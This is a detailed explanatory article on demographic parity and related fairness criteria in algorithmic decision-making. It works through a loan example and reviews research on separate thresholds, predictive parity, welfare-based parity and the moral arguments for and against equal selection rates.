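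Scenario 3 is different because selection would harm a third of the protected group. If the system selects 60% of each group, the last protected person selected gains only 0.1, while the next person in line from the other group would have gained 0.7. At 80%, the last protected person selected loses 0.2. No value of α equalises the rates at 80%, because the welfare-maximising policy never selects people whom selection would harm while others could still benefit, so the protected group's selection rate stays below two-thirds.

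Chen and colleagues also tested equal opportunity and predictive parity. When a system selects far fewer people than are qualified, equal opportunity usually corresponds to a smaller α than demographic parity does, and predictive parity holds almost automatically. These results assume that the system selects the qualified members of each group first, which the bank in the loan example cannot do.

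The exact value of 0.833 means little because it depends on people's starting utilities. If we added 10 to everyone's utility, so that Ann started with 14 and Ben with 11, the same gains would add 0.13 and 0.09 to welfare at α = 1, and the loan would now go to Ann. The same shift would not change the gap between two groups' average benefits, so utility-based parity is more robust in this respect.

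### When parity harms the disadvantaged group

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu and colleagues studied how lending under fairness constraints later affects borrowers' credit scores. As Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz summarise the result in *Protecting the Protected Group* (2021), both demographic parity and equal opportunity can force a bank to lend to members of a disadvantaged group who are likely to default. The defaults lower the group's average credit score, which harms the group in the long run.

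Something similar happens in the loan example if a default reduces the borrower's benefit by 2 instead of 1. Group 2's average benefit is then 0.36 − 0.28 = 0.08. Its low-income borrowers gain 140 in total from repaid loans and lose 210 from defaults. If the bank stopped lending to them, group 2's average would rise to 0.15, although its approval rate would fall from 50% to 25.5%. But the 140 low-income borrowers who would have repaid would be worse off without their loans.

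Ben-Porat and colleagues identify another problem, which does not depend on delayed effects. A regulator who wants to equalise benefits has to assume utilities that may differ from the true ones. In their example, every borrower benefits equally from a loan, so demographic parity would equalise benefits, but the regulator imposes equal opportunity. Each group has three equally common types of applicant, with the following chances of repaying.

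| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Group B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it lends only to people whose chance of repaying exceeds two-thirds. It approves two-thirds of group A and one-third of group B, which makes B the disadvantaged group. But B has the higher sensitivity, at 100% compared with 6/7, or about 86%, in A. The bank could equalise sensitivity by lending to some type 3 applicants in A, but most of them would default, so it loses less money by refusing one in seven of B's creditworthy applicants. The regulator meant to help group B, but requiring equal sensitivity lowers B's average benefit from 1/3 to 2/7.

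The researchers prove that this cannot happen if the assumed and true utilities agree on which group was worse off before the regulator intervened. The most profitable way to meet the constraint is then to keep all existing loans to the worse-off group and perhaps add more. So the regulator only needs to identify the disadvantaged group correctly, which is often much easier than getting the utilities right.

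The theorem does not guarantee that the group will gain anything, though. If the regulator in the example had imposed demographic parity, the bank would have halved its lending to group A and left group B no better off, because any additional borrowers in group B would certainly default. The proof also assumes that no type of borrower can expect to lose from a loan, on the grounds that such people would not apply. If applicants are too optimistic about their chances, additional loans can harm the group, as Liu and colleagues warned.

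### Comparing trade-offs before choosing a policy

A regulator who imposes a criterion in advance may not know what trade-offs it will involve. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) proposes mapping the possible trade-offs first. It models three parties: a decision-maker such as a bank, the people it makes decisions about, and a social planner who cares about how benefits are distributed between groups. The planner wants either to minimise the gap between groups or to maximise the benefit of the worst-off group. The paper calculates the results of many policies and discards any policy that is worse than another for both the decision-maker and the planner. The parties then choose among the rest.

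In an example with German credit data, the planner's goal greatly affected how much utility the lender lost. With separate rules for men and women, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility under maximin, but less than 75% when the gap between the groups was eliminated.

Gupta and colleagues also recommend considering policies that make some decisions partly at random, especially for people near the threshold. Suppose one policy earns a bank 100 and leaves group 1 ahead by 10, while another earns 80 and leaves group 2 ahead by 10. If the bank tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between them, it can expect to earn 90 with no gap between the groups.

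They compared fixed thresholds with randomised rules on five data sets. The table shows how close the available trade-offs come to the ideal on new data when the planner wants to minimise the gap. A score of 1 would mean the bank and the planner could both get their best result at once.

| Data | One rule for everyone: fixed, randomised | Separate rules for each group: fixed, randomised |
|---|---|---|
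| Synthetic credit | 0.26, 0.48 | 0.81, 0.87 |
| Synthetic hiring | 0.25, 0.47 | 0.88, 0.91 |
| German Credit | 0.29, 0.31 | 0.63, 0.96 |
| Home Credit | 0.01, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98 |
| Sepsis patients | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.98, 0.99 |

Randomising a single rule helped a great deal on three data sets but very little on the German credit and sepsis data. Using separate rules made a larger difference on every data set, but it may be illegal. Under maximin, randomising changed no score by more than 0.02.

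In a further test on the synthetic credit data, randomising helped only if the lender gained more from a repaid loan than it lost from a default. Most lenders lose more from a default, so the method may be less useful for ordinary loans than the table suggests. Randomising can also give two identical applicants different decisions by chance, which a bank would have to justify to the one it refused.

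### Who sets the values

All these results depend on what each decision is worth to the people it affects, so a bank that sets the values itself can influence an audit's result. Suppose a repaid loan is worth +1 to the applicant, a default −1, and the refusal of a creditworthy applicant −d. The bank refuses 150 creditworthy applicants in group 1 and 90 in group 2, so the average benefits are 0.40 − 0.15d and 0.22 − 0.09d. These are equal at d = 3, and a bank that persuaded its auditor to use this value would pass without changing any decisions. At any higher value, group 1 would be worse off than group 2.

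Hertweck and colleagues set this loss at a tenth of the gain from a repaid loan, assuming that another bank would approve the applicant. That assumption fails if every bank uses a similar model. The researchers want experts and the people affected to set the values together, and they define benefit as what people have reason to want, which may differ from what they actually want. An applicant with a 40% chance of repaying may still want the loan, and refusing it for the applicant's own good also protects the bank's profits.

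Comparing benefits between people is harder still. Suppose approval makes 1.25 times as much difference to members of group 2, who have fewer alternatives, and that repayment doesn't affect its value. There are two ways to put this on a scale:

- If refusal is worth 0 to everyone, approval is worth 1 in group 1 and 1.25 in group 2. Average benefits are equal if the bank approves 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 2.
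- If approval is worth 0 to everyone, refusal is worth −1 in group 1 and −1.25 in group 2. Average benefits are equal if the bank approves 50% of group 1 and 60% of group 2.

Approval makes the same difference to each person in both versions, but the needier group gets fewer loans in the first and more in the second. Choosing between them requires deciding whether the groups are equally well off when refused or when approved, which lending data cannot show. Measuring benefits in money or years of healthy life makes comparison easier, but it leaves out how much more the same sum can matter to a poorer person.

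A decision-maker may also be able to influence who counts as qualified. Blandin and Kash describe people who would reoffend only if a judge sent them to prison. If the judge does so, they reoffend, and equal opportunity excludes them from the comparison. Blandin and Kash propose counting people as qualified if some possible decision would have been good for both them and the decision-maker. In lending, this could include a borrower who defaulted at 30% interest but would have repaid at 10%. But an auditor would have to estimate the results of decisions that nobody made.

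Even with the right values, equal average benefits do not establish that a system is just. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What’s Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, argue that group comparisons detect only whether departures from a just distribution affect some groups more than others. Their example is a bank clerk who tosses a coin for each loan, which treats the groups alike but ignores whether anyone can repay. The groups may still benefit unequally. If a repaid loan is worth +1 and a default −1, coin tosses in the loan example would produce an average benefit of 0.10 in group 1 and −0.05 in group 2.

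In response to doubts about setting values, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues argue that the standard criteria involve the same choices but leave them implicit. An auditor who treats demographic parity as equal benefit assumes that a default is worth as much to the borrower as a repaid loan. This is a good reason not to regard demographic parity as neutral, but it does not make any particular set of values trustworthy.

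An auditor can instead report which values would change the conclusion. Let c be the borrower's loss from a default and d a creditworthy applicant's loss from a refusal. Under the bank's original decisions, group 2 is worse off whenever d is less than 1.5 × (1 + c). People who disagree about the exact values may still agree that d is below that limit.

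## How equal rates are enforced and what it costs

A bank that decides to equalise its approval rates can change its data, the training of its model or its decisions. Before training, it might relabel some past applicants, or transform their features so that the records no longer reveal group membership. During training, it can have the model minimise prediction errors plus a penalty for unequal rates. After training, it can keep the model and change only how scores lead to approvals.

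Hu and colleagues note that decision-stage methods are the easiest to add to an existing system. These methods also suit demographic parity, because selection rates do not depend on outcomes. In *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025), Say, Denis and Pinot train a classifier on people with recorded outcomes, then adjust its decisions using N other people whose outcomes are not recorded. They prove that the expected gap in selection rates exceeds the user's target by at most a constant times log N ÷ √N, so quadrupling N roughly halves this limit. Enforcing equalized odds this way would require recorded outcomes for the adjustment as well as the training.

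### A separate threshold for each group

Suppose the bank has money for 900 loans and knows only each applicant's income and group. It can equalise its approval rates in four steps:

1. Score every applicant by the repayment rate at their income, which is 0.8 for high incomes and 0.3 for low ones.
2. Divide the loans by the applicants to get the common rate: 900 ÷ 2,000 = 45%.
3. Rank each group separately by score.
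4. Approve the top 45% of each list.

The top 450 people in group 1 all have high incomes. Group 2 has only 300 high-income applicants, so the bank also approves 150 low-income applicants. The threshold is 0.8 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. Many applicants tie at those scores, and the bank could choose among them by lottery.

| Rule | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 2 | Expected repayments |
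|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold (everyone with a high income) | 600 (60%) | 300 (30%) | 480 + 240 = 720 |
| Separate thresholds | 450 (45%) | 450 (45%) | 360 + 285 = 645 |
| Lottery among all applicants | 450 (45%) | 450 (45%) | 270 + 202.5 = 472.5 |

Under equal rates, the bank refuses 150 high-income people in group 1 who would get loans under a single threshold, and 120 of them would repay. It lends instead to 150 low-income people in group 2, of whom 45 would repay, so it receives 75 fewer repayments.

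No other rule with these rates and this information does better, because replacing an approved applicant with a lower-scoring one from the same group always reduces expected repayments. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) cites earlier proofs that separate thresholds are also optimal for conditional demographic parity and equal opportunity.

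A bank that can choose how many loans to make, and wants as few errors as possible, would normally approve everyone with a score above ½. Under demographic parity, its best thresholds are

½ + λ/n₁ in group 1 and ½ − λ/n₂ in group 2,

where n₁ and n₂ are the groups' shares of all applicants and λ is whatever number makes the selection rates equal. The two thresholds are the same only if λ = 0, which means that a single threshold of ½ already gives equal rates. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) uses classifiers of this form in a proof about biased training data.

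### Group membership and the law

Repayment in the loan example depends only on income, so knowing an applicant's group does not improve the bank's predictions. The bank needs group membership only to equalise approval rates. Under separate thresholds, a high-income applicant has a 100% chance of a loan in group 2 but 75% in group 1, and a low-income applicant has a 21% chance in group 2 but 0% in group 1. The policy therefore violates conditional demographic parity.

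Using separate thresholds also creates a legal difficulty. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* takes two ideas from employment discrimination law. A system shows treatment disparity if it formally treats members of protected groups differently, and impact disparity if its results differ between groups, even unintentionally. Separate thresholds remove an impact disparity by introducing a treatment disparity, so the bank cannot use them where the law forbids lenders to consider group membership.

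Some researchers have tried to satisfy both requirements by using group membership during training but not in the finished classifier. This does not help when income is the only input. The classifier can then equalise the rates only by giving high incomes no advantage, which makes it no better than the lottery. It loses 172.5 more repayments than separate thresholds do.

With more features, a group-blind rule could do better by favouring those common in group 2, such as certain postcodes. But the bank would then be using postcode as a substitute for group, and group 1 applicants living in those postcodes would benefit too. Say and colleagues' method uses group membership when it makes decisions, and they describe the group-blind case as an open challenge.

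In other settings, ignoring group membership makes predictions worse even without a parity requirement. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from American survey data on 18,000 people. They assumed that screening benefits anyone with a risk above 1.5%. A model without race and ethnicity missed nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and recommended screening for about 9% of White patients who could expect to be worse off for it.

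The more accurate model put 76% of White patients and 93% of Asian patients above the 1.5% screening threshold. To screen 85% of each group, roughly the overall rate, a clinic would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for White patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. This would leave some people in both groups worse off.

### How large the cost is

In the loan example, equal rates reduce the number of repaid loans by about 10% and lower accuracy from 74.5% to 67%. Profit can fall much more. If the bank earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default, its profit falls from 360 to 135, because 75 repaid loans are replaced by defaults.

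The bank might also respond by changing the number of loans. The table compares three common rates, with separate thresholds in each case.

| Common rate | Accuracy | Profit if a default costs 1 | Profit if a default costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65.5% | 360 | 240 |
| 45% | 67% | 390 | 135 |
| 60% | 68.5% | 420 | 30 |

To equalise the rates, a bank that maximised accuracy would raise group 2's rate to 60% and leave group 1's alone. A bank that lost twice as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan would instead cut group 1's rate to 30% and make no additional loans to group 2. Banks switch from the first approach to the second when a default loses them about 1.2 times what a repaid loan earns. Most lenders lose more than that, so a regulator who wants group 2 to get more loans may have to require a minimum number of loans as well as equal rates.

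When base rates differ, even a bank that could predict repayment perfectly would have to make some wrong decisions to satisfy parity. If 60% of a group would repay and the bank approves 45% of it, the bank must be wrong about at least 15% of the group. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) shows that, in general, the two groups' error rates under demographic parity must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. In the loan example, each group's error rate is 33%, so the total is far above the minimum of 15%. Most of the errors occur because income is a weak predictor of repayment.

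Measured losses are often smaller than in this example. In Asiaee and Aryan's 2026 simulation, resetting the thresholds lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city that spends $10,000 on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. The most effective allocation gives them about 30% of the rides and gets 730 additional people to court. The groups are the same size, so equalising the rates means giving Black residents half of the rides, which gets 710 additional people to court. A city might well accept a loss of 20 appearances, but the simulation is deliberately simple, and longer distances would increase the loss.

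Partial parity can reduce accuracy much less than full parity does. Hu and colleagues study scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They start with a known method that gives people at the same rank in their own groups the same new score, a weighted average of the groups' old scores at that rank. For the eight applicants scored earlier (0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 in group 1, and 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 in group 2), the new scores in both groups are 0.75, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.25. The overall mean remains 0.5, which matters when the scores are wages and the employer has a fixed budget.

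An employer could also move everyone only part of the way to the new scores. Going halfway removes half of the disparity but adds only a quarter as much squared error as going all the way, so earlier steps add less error than later ones for the same reduction in disparity. Hu and colleagues suggest using these steps to phase in fairer wages over several periods.

### Careful in one group, careless in the other

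The best-known objection to demographic parity is that a system can select equal shares of two groups but choose suitable people from only one. Moritz Hardt made this objection in a blog post, *approaching fairness* (2016), with the example of a luxury hotel chain that advertises to wealthy white people, who are likely to visit, and to less affluent black people, who are not. The chain satisfies parity if it shows the advertisement to the same share of white people as of black people.

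An advertiser has no obvious reason to waste money like this, but Hardt points out that it can happen without bad intent when there is little data about a minority. The advertiser then knows whom to target in the majority but is close to guessing in the minority. The result is much like the earlier case where the bank chose people from group 2 by lottery.

Hardt also objects that parity rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups. He concludes that parity is both too weak and too strong, though he accepts that it is reasonable for some applications.

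Defenders of parity can reply that careless selection is a separate fault, which a regulator can prohibit separately. Baumann and colleagues define a suitable condition, within-group fairness, which requires everyone selected from a group to have a higher probability of Y=1 than everyone refused from that group. Separate thresholds meet this condition, apart from ties. When the bank uses them, 63% of the people it approves in group 2 repay, compared with 45% under a lottery. A bank that must make 450 loans in group 2 also has a financial reason to choose carefully, since doing so brings 82.5 more repayments.

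Requiring the bank to follow its own ranking addresses deliberate carelessness better than it addresses scarce data. If the bank's scores for group 2 are mostly noise, it can follow its ranking exactly and still choose almost at random. It would need better data about group 2, which neither equal rates nor a rule about rankings can provide.

Adjusting scores for one attribute can leave some subgroups worse off. To protect them, Hu and colleagues propose also requiring the adjusted scores to follow a distribution that an expert chooses, such as a bell curve for university grades. This can make it harder for a subgroup to remain clustered at the bottom, but it does not guarantee that the right people move up.

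### The pull of the larger group

When the common selection rate is not fixed in advance, the relative size of the groups affects what it will be. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, prove that if a person's features and group fully determine the outcome, the most accurate classifier under exact parity selects every group at the majority group's base rate.

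The same error rate produces more errors in a larger group. Suppose a bank could predict every repayment. Group 1 makes up 80% of applicants and has a base rate of 60%, while group 2 makes up the other 20% and has a base rate of 45%. If the bank approved 60% of each group, it would wrongly approve 15% of group 2, or 3% of all applicants. If it approved 45% of each group, it would wrongly reject 15% of group 1, or 12% of all applicants.

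Under approximate parity, how close selection rates are to the majority's base rate depends on the size of the majority. If the majority's share of the population is ½ + δ and the total violation of parity, on Lei and colleagues' measure, is at most ε, every group's selection rate lies within (½ + 1/(4δ)) × ε of the majority's base rate. With an 80% majority and a violation of at most 0.03, every group's rate is within 4 percentage points of that base rate.

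In real data, features rarely determine outcomes, and when they don't, the majority group does not always set the common rate. In the loan example with income alone, the most accurate common rate is 60% when group 1 makes up more than 40% of applicants and 30% when it makes up less. Group 1 can therefore set the rate even as a minority. Lei and colleagues extend their theorem to some cases where outcomes are uncertain, but they could not check whether their data met the conditions the extension requires.

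They also tested the effect in experiments. From COMPAS records on reoffending, they drew a sample that was 80% non-white and 20% white, with 2,500 people for training and 750 for testing. From the Adult census data, they drew one that was 80% male and 20% female, with 15,000 people for training and 5,000 for testing. They trained neural networks with and without a penalty for unequal rates. A third version also guarded against changes in the groups' proportions by training for the worst case among a range of possible proportions. "Selected" in the table means the network predicted reoffending in the COMPAS data or an income above $50,000 in the Adult data.

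| Data | Training | Accuracy | Selected in the minority | Selected in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 68.0% | 25.3% | 54.0% |
| COMPAS | Parity penalty | 66.8% | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| COMPAS | Penalty and worst case | 66.0% | 37.5% | 38.4% |
| Adult | Ordinary | 85.1% | 7.7% | 26.0% |
| Adult | Parity penalty | 83.2% | 22.7% | 25.0% |
| Adult | Penalty and worst case | 82.5% | 15.4% | 16.6% |

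With the parity penalty, nearly all of the change happened in the minority group. The network predicted reoffending for twice as many white defendants as before, while its rate for everyone else hardly changed. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points in both data sets, partly because errors in a fifth of the sample have little effect on the total. In the Adult and COMPAS data, worst-case training gave the groups a common rate that lay between their original ones, and lowered accuracy by less than one further point.

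The pull can also help the minority. In the Adult data, it tripled the share of women the network predicted to have high incomes, which would benefit them if a lender used the predictions.

Lei and colleagues showed more directly who bears the errors by dividing Adult data among four simulated organisations that trained a shared model without pooling their records. One organisation's data were 80% female, and those of the other three were 20% female. A parity penalty reduced the shared model's accuracy from 82.5% to 74.8% for the mostly female organisation, but only from 90.3% to 89.9% for the others. The mostly female organisation could have reached 79.0% by training its own model with the same penalty, so it had a reason not to take part.

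The researchers created the 80/20 splits themselves, and a milder imbalance would produce a weaker effect. The effect also matters less for a bank with a fixed number of loans, because that number determines the common rate. But an organisation that reports only overall accuracy and the remaining gap could easily miss the effect.

### When equal predictive value favours the worst applicants

Under demographic parity, a decision-maker always does best by selecting the highest-scoring people in each group, but Baumann and colleagues prove that under predictive parity, it can be best to select the lowest-scoring people in one of the groups.

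Suppose the bank's predictive value must be exactly 56% in a group where 60% of applicants would repay. Lending to everyone would give 60%, so the bank has to refuse some applicants. At a fixed predictive value, the average loan is worth a fixed amount to the bank, and if that amount is positive, the bank wants to make as many loans as it can. It therefore refuses the applicants who are most likely to repay, because that lowers the predictive value to 56% with the fewest refusals.

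Baumann and colleagues found this result in a simulated population with a base rate of 39% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller, which was a tenth the size of the larger. The bank earned 7 on a repaid loan and lost 3 on a default, so without a constraint it would approve everyone with a repayment probability above 0.30. Under predictive parity, its most profitable policy was to approve applicants in the larger group if their probability was above 0.37, but those in the smaller group only if theirs was at most 0.84. Raising the larger group's predictive value to 60% would have cost the bank more than rejecting the smaller group's applicants who were most likely to repay.

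To satisfy predictive parity with groups of equal size, the bank used ordinary thresholds, but it raised the threshold for the group with the lower base rate from 0.30 to 0.44 and lowered the other group's to 0.08. This made loans harder to get for the group that already received fewer. In the COMPAS data, if failing to detain a future reoffender counted as ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not reoffend, predictive parity lowered the threshold for detaining non-white defendants from 0.15 to 0.05 and raised it for white defendants to 0.27.

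Predictive parity can still be useful as a measurement, since these results concern a decision-maker who maximises its own utility under the constraint. A regulator could block the oddest policies by also requiring within-group fairness. That remedy is not available for sufficiency, because sufficiency leads to within-group unfairness in all but one of the groups, as Baumann and colleagues show. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022) explains that equalized odds can require lotteries because thresholds that equalise sensitivity may not equalise false positive rates.

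### When thresholds miss their aim

Demographic parity avoids these problems, but equal rates may still fail to achieve the goal they were meant to serve. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, apply the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They argue that whether separate thresholds succeed depends on why the groups' rates differed.

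In one example, an employer selects job applicants with a model trained on staff appraisals, and biased managers have lowered the scores of everyone in one group by about the same amount. With a single threshold, applicants from that group need more ability than others to be selected. Lowering their threshold by the size of the bias corrects the error, so the different thresholds hold both groups to the same standard.

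The correction works less well if the bias is uneven. Suppose the employer wants people whose true score is at least 70, and managers have taken 20 points from half the group and none from the rest. Lowering the group's threshold to 60 could produce the right selection rate, but it would select people with a true score of 65 whom managers had scored fairly, and still exclude people with a true score of 75 whom managers had marked down to 55.

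Weerts and colleagues make a similar point about a disease that is equally common in two groups but often causes no symptoms in one of them. The best available test finds fewer cases in that group, so a hospital that treats everyone who tests positive will treat a smaller share of that group. The hospital could equalise the rates by lowering the test's threshold for that group, but it would have no evidence about which of the additional patients are ill, and the treatment has severe side effects. Patients the test misses need a better one.

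## The moral arguments for and against equal rates

Whether equal rates are worth their drawbacks depends partly on why recorded outcomes differ between groups. A bank's records may be wrong, the difference may be real and caused by injustice, or it may be real and have a cause that isn't unjust. The loan example has so far treated Y as the truth. In this section, Y is what the bank recorded, and Y* is whether the applicant would actually repay.

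### Biased records and two worldviews

One argument for equal rates starts from errors in the records:

1. The records understate how many people in group 2 would repay. In truth, the two groups are equally creditworthy.
2. A fair bank responds to people's true creditworthiness, not to errors in its records.
3. The bank should therefore approve both groups at the same rate.

Records can go wrong in this way. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, take an example from Reuben Binns in which lenders let men pay late more often than women, so women who are just as good at repaying have worse credit histories. Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, describe a program that St George's, a British medical school, developed around 1980 to screen applicants. Its developers adjusted it until its scores had a correlation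 of more than 90% with the selection panel's. The program was very accurate when judged against the panel's decisions, but in imitating the panel it reduced the chance of an interview for women and members of racial minorities.

The terms used in this debate come from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016). The paper distinguishes the "construct", which is what a decision-maker wants to know, from what the decision-maker can observe. Because nobody can observe the construct directly, people have to make assumptions about it, which the paper calls worldviews. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the observations reflect the construct accurately. Under "We're All Equal", the groups do not differ in the construct, so any difference in the observations comes from measurement.

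Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, prove that each worldview supports a different criterion. They start from a fault they call disparity amplification, which occurs when decisions differ between groups by more than the truth does:

|P(D=1|G=1) − P(D=1|G=2)| > |P(Y*=1|G=1) − P(Y*=1|G=2)|.

A worldview supports a criterion if, under that worldview, every system that meets the criterion avoids amplification and every perfect system meets the criterion. In their results below, "predictive parity" means its stronger form, sufficiency.

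| Criterion | If the groups are truly equal | If the records are accurate and base rates differ |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Prevents amplification and allows a perfect system | Prevents amplification but rules out a perfect system |
| Equalized odds | Allows amplification | Prevents amplification and allows a perfect system |
| Predictive parity | Allows amplification | Allows amplification |

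Under demographic parity, equal rates make the left side of the inequality zero, so it cannot exceed the right side. If the groups are equally creditworthy, a bank that approved exactly the creditworthy applicants would also approve both groups at the same rate.

When the bank met equalized odds in the earlier example, its approval rates were 56% and 47%, a gap of 9 points. If the repayment records are right, there is no amplification, because the gap is smaller than the 15-point difference in repayment. If the 15-point difference is entirely a recording error, the true difference is zero and the whole 9-point gap is amplification.

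Predictive parity does not limit the gap between the groups' approval rates. A bank could approve 99% of group 1 and 1% of group 2 and still meet the criterion, provided that in both groups about 60% of the approved applicants and 45% of the refused ones would repay.

Choosing the wrong worldview has a cost. If the records are accurate, equal rates force even a bank with perfect foresight to make mistakes.

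Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either worldview is exactly true. They suggest estimating α, the share of the recorded difference that is real, and allowing a gap in selection rates of up to α times the recorded difference. If a third of the 15 points is real, the bank's approval rates may differ by up to 5 points. Demographic parity is the case α = 0. Setting α too low reduces accuracy, and setting it too high allows a gap larger than the real difference. The records alone are not enough to determine α, because they are consistent with any value of it.

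The argument therefore needs both parts of its first premise. Biased records are a reason to correct the bias, but they justify fully equal rates only if correcting it would remove the whole difference between the groups.

### Differences that are real but unjust

A different argument accepts the records:

1. Group 2 really does repay less often, because of past injustice such as underpayment.
2. A bank that refuses people for this reason makes the victims of that injustice worse off again.
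3. Everyone has a moral reason not to carry an injustice forward.
4. The bank therefore has a reason to close the gap in approval rates.

Deborah Hellman calls the wrong in question "compounding injustice". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she thinks other reasons can outweigh the reason to avoid it, so the argument does not establish a duty to equalise rates in every case. Benjamin Eidelson bases a similar concern on consequences. He thinks inequality along lines such as race is harmful, and that banks should care whether their algorithms perpetuate it.

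Foulds and Pan illustrate the argument with an image from a 1965 speech by President Lyndon Johnson. Two men run a hundred-yard race, one with his legs shackled. When the judges stop the race, the shackled man has run ten yards and the other man fifty. Removing the shackles and restarting from there would leave him forty yards behind.

The same image shows a weakness in the step from the third premise to the conclusion. Other runners may be ten or twenty yards behind because of lesser unfairness, and critics of affirmative action have asked why nobody moves them forward. When the bank with 900 loans equalised its rates, it approved 150 low-income applicants in group 2 and none in group 1, although employers may have underpaid some low-income applicants in group 1 too. Equal rates help people according to their group, which is only a rough guide to who has suffered an injustice.

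Hertweck and colleagues examine how far injustice can justify parity. They distinguish people's innate potential, the abilities they develop, and the measurements of those abilities. "Life's bias" affects how potential develops into ability, for example when one group attends worse schools, while measurement bias affects how ability is measured. A natural rule combining the two is that a decision-maker should equalise rates if and only if the groups have the same innate potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has made their measured abilities differ.

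Theories of justice differ on which influences count as "unjust." Luck egalitarians object to any inequality for which people are not responsible. Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect talent and motivation, provided that social class does not influence them and that the institutions that produce them do as much as possible for the least advantaged. Some philosophers see no injustice in parents reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about a group but disagree about whether the rule requires equal rates.

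Hertweck and colleagues then reject the rule, using two invented cases. In the first, every child has the same innate risk of a painful congenital disorder that shortens life, but pollution during pregnancy raises the risk. Discrimination has forced many mothers in one group to live near chemical factories, so their children have the disorder more often. A therapy before birth prevents the disorder but causes regular migraines. With a perfect test, doctors would treat that group more often, but the rule would require them to treat both groups at the same rate. They could do that only by leaving a sick child untreated or by giving a healthy child migraines. Nobody would have a reason to want that, although the difference between the groups is clearly unjust.

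In the second case, drones rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other mostly in the suburbs. Sending drones to the city saves more lives per flight, so people in the first group are ten times as likely to be rescued. No injustice caused this housing pattern. Even so, everyone has the same claim to rescue, and Hertweck and colleagues think fairness favours equal chances, balanced against the number of lives saved. They admit that this case is less conclusive than the first. A utilitarian would send the drones where they save the most people.

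They suggest that judging a criterion also requires asking how the decisions distribute benefits and harms. Lending on limited information distributes them differently from the therapy case. The 45 creditworthy people in group 2 who gained loans under equal rates have an obvious reason to prefer that policy, and the 120 in group 1 who lost theirs have an equally obvious one to oppose it.

### Equality and representation for their own sake

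Some defenders of equal rates think equality is valuable whatever caused the difference between groups. Foulds and Pan imagine a parent with one toy and two children, one of whom has behaved slightly better, and expect most people to think it fairer for the children to take turns than for the better-behaved child to keep the toy. They also distinguish predicting an outcome from distributing a benefit, so even a perfect prediction of who will repay a loan does not settle who should get one.

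That separation is sound, but sharing a toy is a poor analogy for equal rates between groups, because both children get to play with the toy. When a bank approves 45% of each group, the other 55% get nothing, and approved and rejected applicants within a group are as unequal as before. The intuition about sharing would support smaller loans for everyone at least as well as it supports equal approval rates.

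Representation is a better reason in some settings. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues as follows:

1. Senior managers and political leaders make decisions that profoundly affect other people.
2. Their judgements reflect interests that tend to follow demographic lines.
3. Everyone's interests count equally, so each person has a claim that their groups get a fair opportunity to advance their members' interests.
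4. This suggests that groups should have proportional representation among those who hold such positions.

The argument explains why few people would mind if green-eyed people took more mountain holidays than blue-eyed people, since holidaymakers do not govern anyone. Borrowers do not govern anyone either, so the argument does not directly support equal rates for loans.

Equal rates can also counter stereotypes. Foulds and Pan's research group found that an automated career adviser trained on social media data disproportionately recommended computing and executive jobs to boys, and nursing and homemaking to girls. A parity constraint reduced this pattern. The usual objection about merit is weak here, because a career recommendation is not a reward that users earn.

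### Acting without knowing the cause

Often nobody knows whether a disparity is just. Foulds and Pan argue that parity should then be the default if there is good reason to suspect injustice and no evidence of a legitimate cause:

1. Wrongly removing a just disparity harms the advantaged group, and wrongly leaving an unjust one harms the disadvantaged group.
2. Either mistake departs from merit to the same degree, but the advantaged group can usually bear the harm more easily.
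3. If the disparity is at least as likely to be unjust as just, equalising the rates therefore does less expected harm.

Yeom and Tschantz find a similar asymmetry in American employment law, under which an employer may have to justify a disparity but not parity. But the law also restricts what employers can do to avoid a disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which they cite, the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by discarding the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in performance.

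The first premise also fails when being selected can do harm. Under equal rates, most of the additional loans to group 2 would end in default. If the original disparity was legitimate, those borrowers would bear part of the harm from mistakenly equalizing the rates.

Foulds and Pan partly guard against this by requiring that accuracy fall only slightly. In their own work, they typically accept a fair model only if it keeps about 95% of the original model's accuracy. Full parity in the 900-loan case keeps only about 90%, so the bank could move only part of the way towards equal rates.

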